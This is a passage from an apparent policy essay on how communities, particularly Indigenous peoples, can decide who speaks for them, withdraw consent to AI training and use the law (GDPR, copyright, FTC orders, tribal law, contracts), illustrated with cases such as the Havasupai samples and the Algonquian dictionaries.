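In court, it was harder to say whose complaint it was. The tribe sued for itself and, under *parens patriae*, a doctrine that lets a government sue on behalf of its citizens, for its members. Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claims on behalf of its members but allowed it to claim in its own right for fraud, trespass and other wrongs. The court also dismissed the members' claims about informed consent, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law. Arizona's appeals court revived both suits in 2008, but it ruled on how much detail a notice of claim needs and did not decide what the Havasupai had consented to.

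The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a settlement. The university and its governing board apologised and agreed to return the samples to the tribe, compensate 41 individual plaintiffs, open scholarships to members and help the tribe look for outside money for a clinic and a high school. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, put the compensation at $700,000, or about $17,000 a person. The tribe had asked for $50 million. Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* adds that the university was to hand over data from the studies. The announcement contained nothing about retracting the dissertations and papers, which are this case's nearest equivalent to a trained model.

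Much of the trouble arose because the form stated a wider purpose than the one the council had approved. Written rules often allow the same mismatch. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found that some suggest obtaining broad consent for "future research", which lets researchers decide what that includes.

The San of southern Africa objected instead that genomics researchers had avoided their leaders altogether. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) therefore sets out a protocol, managed by the San Council, that runs from the first research idea to publication. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who contributed to the code, asked researchers to come through the door and not the window, and the protocol serves as that door. If researchers break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution and, in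 extreme cases, may list the offenders in a "black book".

A published procedure like this tells outsiders whom to approach. Its main penalty deters people who need to come back, but a company that can copy a website from another continent has less to lose because it doesn't need anyone's collaboration.

### Governments and customary authorities

Where a community has a government, a developer should approach that government first. The Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the policy that Canadian institutions accept as a condition of federal research funding, requires researchers to seek to engage a community's leaders before working on its lands. A study of diabetes in Pond Inlet, for example, needs permission from the Nunavut Research Institute and normally the agreement of the hamlet council. Researchers still need each participant's consent.

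The Canadian policy also warns researchers not to assume that only elected leaders can approve a project. In some communities, custom gives unelected keepers authority over certain knowledge. Métis Elders working to conserve the Michif language may assert their independence from political leaders. Under the policy, researchers should ideally get approval from both the formal leaders and the customary authority. Pine and the two organisations similarly ask companies not to release open models without clear consent from a "community language authority", which need not be the government.

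A government's legal authority may also be limited to a particular territory. According to the Congress of Aboriginal Peoples' *Understanding the Authority and Mandate of Indigenous Organizations* (2022), First Nations in Canada get their authority to govern mainly from the Indian Act, which applies that authority only on reserves. Canada recognises 634 First Nations, while its 25 self-government agreements cover 43 communities. The Congress has a stake in this issue because it claims to represent people who live off reserve. But the Panel on Research Ethics notes that most people who identify as Indigenous live outside separate First Nations, Métis or Inuit communities.

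Where a council has jurisdiction matters less for stories than for taxes or policing. A member who has moved to a city may live outside her council's jurisdiction and still think the council should decide who hears a restricted story. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a council's withdrawal of consent because some community members live elsewhere. It should ask whether those members help choose the council, and whether the council usually decides cultural matters.

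No mandate lets a council use the community's name to stop an assistant from answering questions about the council's own conduct, so a request to do this needs no check of the council's mandate. This follows the reasoning of the Canadian policy, which allows research that critically examines Indigenous governments without the usual engagement of their leaders.

### Associations and data trusts

An association gets its mandate from its members, and it usually covers what they have contributed. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, has turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. It can do this because it holds the recordings. Some groups go further and set up a *data trust*, which *Data trusts in 2020* (Hardinges, 2020) describes as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship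 of data".

Artists have tried several such arrangements. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, compare them by asking what the contributors control at each of three layers:

- *Storage* is where the files sit and who can reach them.
- *Circulation* is the terms on which the work moves, including attribution, licensing, payment and the right to withdraw it.
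- *Learning* covers who may train a model, on what data and under what conditions, and then who holds, adapts and governs the model that results.

The TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative that formed when a gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, linked to the others so that nobody's work depends on a single copy. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the collection, and the trust shares a commission on sales every year. The members therefore govern storage and circulation. A member can withdraw work from the archive, but Perry and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent for a model trained on it.

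The Choral Data Trust got as far as training AI models. Fifteen community choirs from across the UK recorded a songbook that the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote for training choral models. Herndon and Dryhurst then built models for their exhibition *The Call* with researchers from the French institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024). Serpentine (2025), the public art institution that ran the project, describes it as a real-world test of new ways to govern training data. Serpentine appointed a data steward and worked out governance rules with lawyers. Others may use the recordings, including to train models, under a non-commercial licence from Serpentine (2025).

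Unlike most contributors to AI models, the choirs knew what they were recording for and agreed to it. But they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition. Perry and colleagues conclude that creative communities have established consent to training in several places, but that governance of the trained model remains an open question.

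An association's authority to withdraw consent has the same limit. If choirs have authorised a steward only to license their recordings, the steward can refuse a new licence but can't speak for them about how a model sings. An association that wants to negotiate over how a model behaves should ask its members for that power explicitly, preferably before a dispute. It should also decide who does the work. Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid stewardship falls to whoever has the capacity to give it, so the person who answers a company's emails may have the role only because they have time.

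### Assemblies drawn by lot

Some groups, such as disabled people or the people whose photographs are on a social network, have no council to speak for them. For these groups, Kyi and colleagues propose *consent assemblies*, in which randomly chosen people decide on behalf of everyone the data affect. They base this untested design on the citizens' assemblies that governments already use for advice on difficult policies.

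A regulator or company starts the process with a written request that describes what it wants to do with the data, why, and the likely effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, runs the assembly. Organisers of ordinary citizens' assemblies invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and gender. They exclude politicians and anyone with a personal or professional interest. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the members' attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns.

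In the learning stage, companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners explain the proposal, and the members question them. In ordinary assemblies, this can take from a day to a few months.

**Deliberation.** The members debate in small groups and full sessions, with a neutral facilitator. They consider a purpose for the data, such as advertising or training a generative model, rather than a particular company, because a separate assembly for every company would be unmanageable. Ideally, they can also negotiate terms with the organisations that want the data.

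The assembly can accept, refuse or attach conditions, such as limits on which companies may collect the data or how long they may keep it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. If technology or the law changes, an assembly of new members reconsiders the matter.

Their main AI example is an imagined start-up that offers to pay several online platforms for pictures that users uploaded years ago. The platforms would share pictures only from users who had agreed to "sharing data with third parties". But those users could not have foreseen generative AI, and some may since have deleted their accounts. Some pictures also show people who never joined the platforms. Because the platforms can't ask everyone, they request an assembly.

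The data protection authority surveys several thousand people and draws assembly members both from those who uploaded pictures and from those who didn't. It runs another assembly for women and racialised people because of how AI systems have affected them. The start-up and the platforms make their case, and independent lawyers and engineers give their views. The assembly refuses because the old consent is not valid for the new purpose. Another assembly could later consider pictures that people uploaded after they knew about generative AI. Kyi and colleagues wrote the ending themselves, so the example illustrates their design but is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

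Some evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used for same-sex marriage and abortion and France for climate policy, and which Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made permanent. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90 per cent agreement, and nine in ten won more than 70 per cent. A 75 per cent threshold is therefore easier to reach than it sounds. Other research they cite found that assemblies deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate. But these assemblies advised public authorities, which could reject the advice, and none of them gave or refused consent to a company on other people's behalf.

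The design also suits requests for permission better than withdrawals. Only a regulator or a company can start an assembly, so a group that wants to withdraw has to persuade one of them to call it. A right to call an assembly by petition would fix this. Even if 60 per cent of the members want a company to stop, they fall short of the threshold for a recommendation, and the company carries on unless it needs permission to continue. Sun's argument that refusing should require less than consenting suggests a lower threshold for withdrawal.

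It may also be hard to say who belongs in the lottery. A forum can draw from its list of accounts, although some people have several. There is no list of disabled people, and asking people to identify themselves would leave out many who qualify but don't call themselves disabled. An assembly of disabled people could still give a developer better advice than a hand-picked panel, but the developer should be slower to treat its vote as the decision of all disabled people.

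### Doubtful and conflicting claims

A genuine official can sign something without understanding it. In Canada in 2023, someone at an Indigenous organisation signed a contract to improve the look of a database of oral stories without knowing what the project consisted of. The San code calls for researchers to use plain language and give an honest account of possible harms, and developers should do the same for a community withdrawing consent. A council may believe its letter will erase every trace of the archive, or not realise that it could end someone's language lessons. Before acting, the developer should describe in about a page what each requested change would and would not do, and ask the council to confirm it still wants the changes.

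Self-appointed representatives are a more familiar problem. A well-known writer from the community may announce a boycott, or an employee from the community may assure the company that nobody minds. Either may be right, but neither has a mandate, and being paid by the company doesn't give them one. In their code, the San complain of researchers who offered bribes and of a biased paper based on leading questions given to young San trainees. Someone without a mandate can still raise a serious complaint. Tilousi spoke for herself when she questioned the student, and her question was a good reason to look into the samples.

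People also belong to several communities at once. The Canadian policy gives the example of a member of a local Métis community, a graduate students' society and a coalition for Indigenous rights. If an elder in the archive also belongs to a writers' union, the union may be able to refuse training on her published poems and the community may be able to refuse training on her account of a ceremony, but neither can refuse for the other. Permission is harder to settle when two neighbouring peoples share a story, because neither can give it on behalf of the other, although each can object to an assistant telling the story in that people's name.

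Sometimes two legitimate bodies disagree. Under the Canadian policy, researchers should inform their research ethics board when a community's formal leaders and customary authority cannot agree about a project. A company that has no such board could ask both bodies to name an outside mediator. The company will still have to act in the meantime, and it should require stronger evidence of authority for actions that are harder to reverse. A plausible claim of authority is enough for it to instruct its assistant not to imitate elders, because it can cancel the instruction later. It should have much better evidence before it publishes a model's weights with only one body's permission, because it can never get them back. Leaving the archive out of a long training run falls in between, since restoring it may mean waiting for the next run.

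### Checking the email about the archive

Suppose the community has three relevant bodies. An elected council runs its schools and land. A volunteer association runs the archive under rules the contributing families agreed to. Forty keepers, who sent the email as the "Council of Elders", decide by custom who may hear restricted stories. Each request then needs a different check.

| Request | Who can make it | Evidence |
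|---|---|---|
| Leave the archive out of the next model | The association | Its rules about reuse of the recordings, and a record of its decision |
| Stop imitating elders in general | The elected council, after hearing the elders | A council resolution |
| Withhold restricted stories | The keepers | The council's confirmation, or older documents that describe the keepers' role |

The company should write to the council and the association at their published addresses, not just reply to the email. It can ask who made the decision, under what rule, and whether members had a chance to object. It doesn't need to know how each person voted, and it shouldn't ask whether the decision was wise. The warnings printed beside the restricted stories may well name the keepers. If they do, they are particularly good evidence, because they predate any dispute with the company.

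Meanwhile, the company can tell the assistant to stop imitating elders and to withhold the stories that carry warnings. If the council says the keepers have no such authority, the company should keep withholding the stories until the two bodies or a mediator settles the matter, because nobody can make a listener forget a story. If an elder objects to an imitation of her own voice, her objection is enough without a resolution from anyone else.

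If the community had no council, it could try an assembly, but the usual 10,000 invitations would reach half the community, and a random assembly of 100 would have about a four in five chance of including none of the forty keepers. The assembly could reasonably decide whether the assistant should keep teaching the language, but it would have to call the keepers as witnesses on restricted stories, and probably defer to them.

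If the member abroad cannot vote in council elections, the council's resolution is weaker evidence of what members like her want. What the company owes her if she disagrees is a separate question. The company should also record which body made each request and when, because next year's council may want the lessons expanded.

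## Finding out what the law will enforce

A community can make its decision through the right body and still find that no court will enforce it. The laws that apply to AI models mostly give rights to individuals, copyright owners and regulators, and a community is usually none of these. Enforcement also depends heavily on where the company is based, trains its models and sells them. Suppose the company in the archive example sells its assistant in both the European Union and the United States.

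### Stopping further use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It applies to companies established in the EU wherever the people in the data live, but to other companies only when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor them. A community outside Europe may therefore have no claim under the GDPR against an American company with no European office.

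Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person who has consented to the use of her data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If an elder agreed in 2023 to let a company train on her recorded life story and changed her mind in 2026, the company can't rely on her old consent to use the recording for its next model, but its training of the current model was still lawful.

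Article 7(3) doesn't help people who were never asked for consent. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on a different legal ground, *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. It must need the data and have no less intrusive way to reach its goal. The interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. An elder who recorded her life for her grandchildren in 2009 has a good argument that she couldn't have expected her recording to be used to train an AI model.

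She can also object under Article 21 for reasons relating to her particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB suggests that developers could go further by offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts, or by waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to act. It lists these as ways for a developer to strengthen its case for using the data, so people have no right to demand them.

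EU governments want to settle the argument over legitimate interest in the developers' favour. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, but would keep the balancing test and the right to object (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Data with the names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a company that can't work out who the people are. Replacing names with codes would be a weak protection in a community of 20,000, where a ceremony and two cousins may be enough to identify someone, although the data would then arguably still count as personal. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, and only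 then can it negotiate with the Council (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

All these rights belong to individuals, so the keepers of the archive's restricted stories can't object on behalf of 20,000 people. Article 80 lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain or sue for her if the body has public-interest aims and is active in data protection. EU countries may also let such bodies act without being appointed. The association that runs the archive might not qualify, but its members could appoint an established privacy group instead. However, much of the archive isn't personal data under the GDPR, which doesn't cover information about dead people, a creation story or a table of verbs.

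Copyright law traditionally covers stories and songs. In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. A rightholder can prevent this by expressly reserving the right, and for works on the web the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations mining for scientific purposes can ignore the reservation. A reservation the archive adds now would apply to future copying but probably wouldn't make copies from 2023 unlawful.

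Only a rightholder can make a reservation, and much of what a community regards as its own has no rightholder. Copyright belongs to identifiable authors of original works, and in the EU it generally ends 70 years after the author's death. A story retold for centuries has no such author. Copyright also doesn't cover a language, a style of storytelling or a fact. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) mentions an 1890 recording of the Passamaquoddy language, which the Passamaquoddy Tribe couldn't access again until the 1980s. The speaker almost certainly died too long ago for copyright in the words to survive in most countries.

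The elders do have one right that doesn't depend on how old the story is or who created it. A 1996 treaty on performers' rights covers people who perform "expressions of folklore", so in countries that apply it, an elder can control copies of a recording of her own telling for at least 50 years. But she can't use this right to stop someone else from telling the story, or an AI assistant from imitating how she tells it. Developers may also argue that the mining exception covers the recording.

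### Taking the archive out of an existing model

A copyright owner's right to demand changes to a finished model depends on whether the model contains a copy of the work. Two European courts gave different answers to that question within a week of each other.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the picture agency Getty sued Stability over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court in London disagreed, because the model's weights did not store any of Getty's pictures and never had. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

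On 11 November the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI argued that its models held only probabilities, and these were often close to 100 per cent for each successive token, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The law firm CMS reports that the court found it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as values spread over many parameters, since the model could still produce them in recognisable form.

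The Munich Regional Court accepted that the mining exception covers copying works to prepare a training set, but held that it does not cover the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It also rejected OpenAI's argument that authors who put their lyrics online had implicitly consented, which is good news for a community whose archive went online with a notice welcoming learners.

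Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics and not to store them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter would satisfy the first prohibition, but the second seems to require changing the model or hosting it in another country. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

The two rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show that the models recited its authors' lyrics. The archive community could show this only for the few stories that the assistant has memorised. So even if higher courts adopt the Munich reasoning, it would give a community the right to remove a few memorised passages, but not to stop the assistant from imitating its elders.

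A third opinion came on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian web publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot had used its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, concluded that the mining exception generally allows the training of language models (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thought the court shouldn't decide the point in this case, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes his views on such hypothetical questions as sometimes provisional. The judges don't have to follow him and have yet to rule.

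**Personal data in the weights.** The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase data about them that it has processed unlawfully. Whether this right applies to the model itself depends on whether the model is anonymous. In the EDPB's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used.

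If the model isn't anonymous and the training was unlawful, a regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order has to be proportionate, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and alternatives such as retraining. The archive is a millionth of the training set, so a regulator would be very unlikely to order the company to destroy the assistant. A small speech model built almost entirely on the elders' recordings would be a much stronger candidate for such an order.

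The EDPB also expects a company that obtains the model from the original developer to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found an infringement. This gives a community some leverage over companies that download published weights, because a ruling against the developer makes it harder for those companies to say they didn't know about the infringement.

But if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it and that the original unlawfulness doesn't affect its later use. So the GDPR wouldn't stop an assistant from continuing to talk like an elder if the model no longer contained any elder's name or life story.

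The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models, using its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

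These orders go further than anything a European regulator is likely to do to a general assistant, but they concerned specialised products whose makers had deceived people or broken a rule about children. Only the FTC can bring such a case. A community can send it a complaint, and would have the best chance if the company had promised the association not to train on the archive and then trained on it anyway. A company that scraped a public website without promising anything is much harder to accuse of deception.

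US copyright litigation has so far led more to payment than to deletion. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a defence that permits some unauthorised copying, but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each eligible book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office were eligible, and few communities will have registered an online archive.

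### Changing what the assistant does

Szpunar's opinion also contains some of the most promising law on the assistant's answers. When a chatbot fetches an article from a publisher's website and uses it to write an answer, he would consider whether it obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. He would also consider whether the answer only reports facts or recognisably reuses the article's wording, so that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

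The opinion concerns a special right of press publishers, which an archive of stories doesn't have, but a court might reason similarly about ordinary copyright. If it did, the association could object when the assistant fetches and closely follows a text it holds the rights to. It would have no such claim over the student's history lesson, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Szpunar warns that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

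It doesn't address most of the complaint about elders. The songwriters in the GEMA case similarly objected that ChatGPT attributed altered versions of their lyrics to them. They said this violated their *personality rights*, which protect a person's identity and reputation in German law. The court found a copy of the lyrics inside the model but dismissed this part of the case, so the songwriters got no remedy for being credited with words they hadn't written. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), legal scholar Guido Westkamp thinks it almost impossible to develop rights against AI from such interests under current EU law. He blames a debate that concentrates on training and on how long copies last.

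Some laws protect a person's voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers any sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether recorded or simulated. An elder whose voice the assistant cloned could use a law like this, but it wouldn't help against text in an elder's style or a synthetic voice that sounds like elders in general.

The law of confidence may offer a better route for restricted stories. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), members of the Pitjantjatjara people persuaded an Australian court to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford, which contained ceremonial secrets that Pitjantjatjara men had told him in confidence in 1940. They didn't need to own any copyright, but the information had to be secret. A judge may find that a community gave up that secrecy by putting the stories on a public website, even with warnings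 beside them. The community should therefore move restricted stories behind a login before it starts arguing about them.

**Mistakes.** The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. An elder could make the same kind of complaint if the assistant falsely said she had a criminal conviction. But nobody has a legal right to accurate statements about their language or their people's history. Gray and colleagues report that a fluent Navajo speaker tested ChatGPT and found that it confidently made up Navajo words. The GDPR offers no remedy for this because no individual's data were wrong.

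The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and ethnic origin. According to Cornelißen, the Council's proposed amendments would add a rule that a company finding leftover sensitive data in its training material must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. For archives full of religious and ethnic detail about living people, this would amount to a right to suppression, though each person would still have to rely on it individually.

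**Discrimination.** An EU directive from 2000 bans discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in areas such as employment, education and housing. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read. Meters elsewhere were at about eye level. A shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained, and the Court of Justice held that the ban could protect her too, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

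If a hiring system marks down a member of the archive community, that person could rely on the same directive, and in some countries an equality body or association can bring the case. Disabled people have comparable protection at work. But the law covers decisions about jobs, homes and services, and an assistant that gives a student a condescending account of the community isn't making such a decision.

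**Defamation.** To sue for defamation over a condescending or false account, a claimant must normally show that it referred to her in particular. In *Knupffer v London Express Newspaper* (1944), a newspaper attacked an association of Russian émigrés that had only 24 members in Britain. The head of the British branch sued and lost, because the article was about the association and not about him. A member of a community of 20,000 would lose for the same reason if she sued because an assistant called the community's ceremonies an excuse for drinking. In England, the council can't sue over criticism of itself either, because the House of Lords ruled in 1993 that elected authorities must remain open to uninhibited public criticism. The dead can't sue. Some countries have criminal laws against inciting hatred of ethnic groups, but these cover much worse statements and leave prosecution to the state.

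Regulators sometimes act on conduct directly. In 2024 the FTC banned the company Rytr from offering a tool that wrote fake customer reviews. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, citing the new administration's policy on AI, so a community that relies on a regulator can lose its protection when the people running it change.

### Governing the model

Indigenous rights support the demand to govern the model more directly than they support communities' other demands. Under Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), Indigenous peoples have the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions, and their intellectual property over them. Other articles call for free, prior and informed consent, for example before a state passes laws that may affect Indigenous peoples. Article 11 calls for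 states to provide redress for cultural and spiritual property taken without that consent.

But the Declaration doesn't bind companies, and it doesn't by itself bind states as a treaty would. In 2021 Canada passed an act that commits its government to bring federal law into line with the Declaration. The act helps a First Nation challenge the government, and perhaps persuade it to legislate about AI, but it doesn't give the First Nation a claim against a developer. In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal's recommendations in Wai 262 would have given guardians something to enforce if the government had adopted them.

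In 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted the newest treaty, the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge. An applicant for a patent on, say, a medicine based on a plant and a people's knowledge of it would have to disclose which people provided the knowledge, but the treaty doesn't require their consent. It binds only states that join it. It doesn't cover stories, songs or languages, and it applies to AI models only if a patent is involved.

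**Tribal law.** The 575 federally recognised Tribal Nations in the United States can make law, which most communities cannot. Gray and colleagues call the digital side of this power "Tribal Digital Sovereignty". Within its territory, a nation can write rules for data and AI into its legal code and decide which tools its schools and clinics use.

A tribe has much less power over outsiders than over its own members. In *Montana v United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally lack civil authority over non-members on land that non-members own within a reservation. It made exceptions for people who enter into a consensual relationship with the tribe, such as a contract, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare. Later rulings tied both exceptions to what people do inside the reservation. A tribal court would therefore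 struggle to establish jurisdiction over a company that copies a website from a data centre in another state, because the company has no agreement with the tribe and has not acted on the reservation.

Tribal Nations therefore often end up suing over data under laws other than their own, as the Havasupai did in Arizona. Gray and colleagues give the more recent example of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which has sued the Lakota Language Consortium. The tribe accuses the consortium of exploiting elders to make language recordings and then refusing to share the recordings with the tribe.

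**Contracts.** Of the legal tools available today, only a contract can give a community a continuing say over a model. The community needs something the company still wants, such as new recordings, corrections from fluent speakers or permission to use its name. In return, it can require the company to ask again before each release, let the community test the assistant, stop the assistant from imitating elders, and delete any model trained on the new recordings if the company breaks the agreement. A Tribal Nation can also require that disputes go to its own courts, which also brings the company within the first *Montana* exception, at least for its conduct on the reservation. The contract does not bind the rival company, which has not signed it.

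### Legal routes for the archive example

The archive community can improve its position cheaply before it threatens anyone. If the visiting linguist who holds the copyright in the recordings transfers it to the association, the association can opt the recordings out of data mining and sue over passages a model has memorised. Living elders can each appoint the same privacy group to object on their behalf. The table applies if the community has taken both steps and the GDPR applies to the company.

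| Request | Legal route | Who can use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the archive out of the next model | Copyright reservation in the EU | The association, for works it now owns | Good prospects, but not for old stories without an owner |
| | GDPR objection | Each identifiable living person | Good prospects for her own data only |
| Take the archive out of the current model | Copyright claim like GEMA's | The association | Removal or blocking of memorised passages, if higher courts agree |
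| | GDPR erasure | Each identifiable living person, or a regulator | Removal of her data; an order to delete the whole model is very unlikely |
| Stop imitating elders | Voice laws such as Tennessee's | An elder whose own voice the assistant copies | A ban on the cloned voice, but not on imitating elders in general |
| Withhold restricted stories | Law of confidence | The keepers | Uncertain, because the stories were on a public website |
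| Treat members fairly | Discrimination law | The member affected, sometimes an equality body | Good prospects for jobs, housing and services |
| Describe the community accurately | None for the group | No one, unless an error concerns an identifiable person | Voluntary correction |
| Govern the model | Contract | The council or the association | Whatever the company will agree to |

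## Stopping further use of the data

A community's simplest request is that companies stop using its data, and it can start acting on this without waiting for a court. It can look for copies of the data, ask their hosts to delete them, publish a refusal that crawlers can read, and set terms for anything it shares later. These steps don't change existing models, but they can keep the data out of future ones.

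### The Algonquian dictionaries

The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has spent more than 20 years building dictionaries, verb guides and a linguistic atlas with speakers of Algonquian languages, which are spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains. People look up over a million words a year in its 12 online dictionaries. In 2023, three outside groups wanted its data.

Linguists at a European university were studying how word forms change, mostly in Indo-European languages, and wanted to add Algonquian ones. They asked to scrape the verb guides and archive the results, then worked out a data agreement with the project that was restrictive enough to respect the OCAP principles. The Indigenous group still refused. The linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out of their research.

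The group refused because a computer science professor's team had used its language data without permission. The professor had tried to recruit Indigenous organisations and scholars to work on machine translation, but they said they weren't interested. The professor's students then asked for the full databases of one language. The project told them they needed the language group's permission, but the team mined every trilingual example in the dictionary anyway. In October 2023 the team presented the results at a conference and claimed to have collaborated with the group. One of the dictionary's co-editors, an Indigenous scholar, happened to be attending. The organisations concerned and the dictionary's four editors signed a letter demanding that the team delete the data from all repositories, corpora and backups, and stop using the word "collaboration".

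In the third case, an Indigenous organisation hired a web design company to improve the look of its database of oral stories. The company scraped the audio, text and video from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes, and put it on a commercial server whose exact terms nobody knows. The organisation paid a large sum and got its stories back in worse condition. A tenth of the money would probably have paid for a proper update.

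The project has since halted some of its work on open access, open-source software and tools that let other programs query the dictionaries. It also posted a notice on its credits pages forbidding data mining and scraping. The first version forbade mining "without permission", but the project soon realised it had nobody to handle the requests, so it switched to a flat refusal, which took less work than a consent procedure. Linguists who had asked for permission lost access because of a team that hadn't waited for an answer.

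### Finding the copies

The co-editor found the mined sentences by chance. A community that wants to search more systematically can start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that copies several billion pages a month. Developers filter its archives into their own training sets. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* lists C4, FineWeb, DCLM and more than 50 others, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times. A page that Common Crawl copies once can therefore end up in dozens of files with different names.

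The association that runs the archive can look up the archive's web address in Common Crawl's public index and check its server logs for CCBot, the name Common Crawl's crawler uses. These checks find copies taken from the archive's own site. To find copies taken from other websites, the association can search open training sets for distinctive sentences from the stories. It should use only unrestricted stories, because typing a restricted sentence into someone else's search tool discloses it to whoever runs the tool.

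Companies that don't publish their training data are harder to check. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian, but the Open University's *Cultural Case Study* points out that OpenAI's paper doesn't explicitly state where the recordings came from. Few organisations hold that much recorded speech in either language, so a community may have a good idea of the source, but it can't confirm it without the company's help.

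Searching a dataset takes work, even when the dataset is open. LAION-5B, a collection of links to images, came with a search tool that its developers said would let people find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) objects that this leaves the job to individuals, who may never have heard of the dataset. An association can at least do the search once for all its members.

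### Refusing at the source

Most websites that refuse AI training do so in a file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. Under a convention from 1994, a crawler reads this file before copying anything and skips anything it is told not to copy. A site can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away from all its pages, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores the request.

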